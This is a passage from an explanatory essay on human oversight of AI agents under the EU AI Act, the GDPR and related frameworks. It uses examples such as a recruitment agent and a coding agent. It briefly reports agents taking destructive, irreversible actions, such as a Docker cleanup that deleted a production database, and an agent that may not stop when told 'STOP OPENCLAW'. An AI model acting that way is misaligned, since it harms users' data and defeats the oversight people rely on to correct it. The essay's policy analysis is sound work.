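| What the supervisor must be able to do | With the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it rejects everyone who had one |
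| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a ranked list invites agreement |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means "qualified" or "better than 80% of applicants" |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite someone the agent rejected |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the emails partway through |

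The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. A recruiter can disregard a ranking before it affects any applicant, but once the agent has sent 390 rejections, an applicant may have accepted another job before the recruiter reverses the mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's actions isn't effective enough, the requirement of effective oversight obliges providers to design for supervision in advance. The recruitment agent could, for example, hold every email until someone has looked at the list of rejections.

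The article is weak on automation bias. Supervisors must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but no clause explicitly requires providers to measure or reduce it. An on-screen warning would probably change little, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. A warning might not satisfy the law either, because the oversight as a whole still has to be effective. But the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so it is unclear whether stopping 14% of harmful actions would count as effective.

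Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before a customer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, *deployers*, the organizations that use a system in their work, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk even when used as instructed.

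A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to change the ranking lacks authority. A recruiter with an hour to review 400 applications has nine seconds for each, which a regulator might regard as a lack of support. But the article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organize their own resources.

### Which agents the duties cover

The act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are subject to the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, but the high-risk requirements apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. An agent can qualify as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use on a closed list. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement,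 migration, and justice and democratic processes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules they trigger. Agents that handle recruitment or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but those that process invoices normally aren't. Coding agents mainly face transparency rules and, if their code goes into products, the EU's product security law.

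On this reading, an agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside Article 14, despite the disruption it caused. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The last two criteria could cover an agent that deletes production data, whatever business uses it.

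Makers of general-purpose agents may also have more duties than they expect. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could affect chatbots and agents. A customer can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, as a company might by using a coding agent to sort job applications.

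Providers can't avoid the duties by dividing the work among several agents, because the European Commission would assess linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. They also can't make a high-risk system low-risk just by adding a person who approves its output, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amending law to July 27, 2026.

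Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official standards. By October, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others, including the one on human oversight.

There is also little guidance on agents. The draft guidelines from May 2026 deal only with classification and aren't binding. The Commission has promised separate guidance on the requirements and describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the act's advisory forum discussed agents in November as one possible subject for future work.

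### Automated decisions and rules for agents

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

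Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so involving a person can take a decision outside it. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators don't accept token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The recruiter with nine seconds per applicant may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

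Most agent actions, such as deleting a database, fall outside this rule because they aren't decisions about a person. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, focuses on the agent's actions instead. It recommends that organizations limit an agent's tools and access in advance and decide when a person must give approval, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking whether that oversight remains effective.

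Singapore's framework would require approval for the Docker command, whatever industry the programmer works in, because the command permanently deletes data. But the framework is voluntary, and an approval checkpoint works only if someone reads the prompt.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that oversight rules can do harm even when agencies follow them. He examined 41 policies and found that they give people a job the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. People defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse.

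His second argument is that having a person involved makes flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency might hesitate to let an algorithm deny benefits on its own, but go ahead if a caseworker signs each denial. If the caseworker signs nearly everything, applicants get almost the same results as from the algorithm alone. But the agency can now say that a human made the decision, and both it and the vendor can avoid answering for the system's errors.

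Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could proceed only if the public approved its case through a democratic review. For a recruitment system, an employer might gather this evidence by planting 100 wrongly rejected applications and counting how many rejections the recruiters reverse. If they reverse 14, the employer needs another safeguard.

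From December 2, 2027, the AI Act will require some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe their human oversight measures, but the act doesn't explicitly require them to show that those measures catch errors.

Green's proposal is harder to apply to private companies because they don't normally put their software to a public vote. A small business couldn't run a study every time it adopted an agent. Providers could test oversight with typical users, although the results might not hold for a customer with busier staff. Poor results wouldn't be enough to reject the system, since the people who did the work before may have made more mistakes than the system does under oversight.

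### Why keep a human duty?

People catch errors that automated checks miss, as the project maintainers in METR's study did. If a law let companies remove people from oversight altogether, those corrections would be lost.

A human duty also gives affected people someone to appeal to. Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the agent overlooked a qualification. The person who handles the complaint has one case and a specific claim to check, and complaints probably contain a much higher share of errors than routine decisions do. The research on rare targets suggests that people do better under those conditions. An appeal helps only those who know about the decision and object to it, which is one reason the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

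Accountability is a third reason, because someone has to explain the decision, repair the harm and change the process. The company that chose the system can be held accountable instead of the person who clicked "approve", and it usually has more power to do all three.

Passi and Singh expect failures to remain an ordinary part of agents' work even as agents improve, so they think users will still be needed. They object to making users responsible for systems that were not designed to be supervised.

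### The fortieth prompt

Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that human operators can take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts emphasized the pilots' errors more than the automation that had shaped their skills and the situation they faced.

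Suppose a programmer approves 39 harmless commands in a session, and then approves the Docker cleanup as the fortieth. The log records the programmer's name beside the command that deleted the database, but not that the agent's maker chose to show a line of raw text, that the employer kept no backup, or that a manager wanted the job finished by five.

In Anthropic's experiment, only about 5% of testers refused the dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. If programmers at this company refused about as often, a colleague in this programmer's place would have prevented about one such deletion in 20. A nightly backup would have limited the loss to a day's work almost every time. The employer could have arranged the backup, but the programmer may not have had permission to.

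This doesn't excuse every approval. A programmer who knew that the volume held the database, or who had turned off the backups, had more control over the outcome and deserves more of the blame. Blame also depends on whether the company gave the programmer a realistic chance to refuse, since someone who stops the agent 40 times a day may get in trouble for working slowly.

Legal liability is a separate question that depends partly on who suffered the loss and what they lost. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, one of the laws that Nannini and colleagues consider relevant to agents, treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and lets individuals claim compensation when a defect destroys their data, unless they use that data professionally. A European company in PocketOS's position would therefore have to seek compensation another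 way, such as through its contracts with the agent's maker and the hosting company.

### Dividing the work between builders and deployers

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to create the conditions for oversight before anything goes wrong. Their recommendations are general, but the disk cleanup gives an idea of what each might involve:

| Responsible | Recommendation | In the disk cleanup |
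|---|---|---|
| Builder | Let users trace a result to the steps behind it | Clicking "12 GB freed" lists the deleted volumes |
| Builder | Offer usable controls and explain their effects | A setting forbids deleting stored data and says what that includes |
| Builder | Show what this user needs for this task | The prompt warns about the database instead of listing every command |
| Deployer | Secure access to logs and independent review, and define incidents in advance | The company can get the full record without relying on the vendor's goodwill |
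| Deployer | Give overseers time, training and authority | The programmer may halt the job or revoke the agent's credentials, even if it misses the deadline |
| Deployer | Organize oversight at several levels | The programmer reviews the plan, the team has an escalation path, and the company audits incidents |

The AI Act similarly divides duties between providers and deployers. Passi and Singh's version would cover agents that aren't high-risk, and explicitly counts review as part of a person's job, with time set aside for it. Their fieldwork supports the claim that users need this help, but they haven't tested whether these measures reduce errors. The measures also cost money, and a company that can blame the programmer has less reason to pay for them.

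This division of responsibility works less well for people who run agents on their own computers. Summer Yue chose the agent, connected it to her inbox and supervised it herself, with no employer involved. The AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes as deployers. These users depend heavily on the builder's defaults, including whether the agent recognizes "STOP OPENCLAW" as an order to stop.
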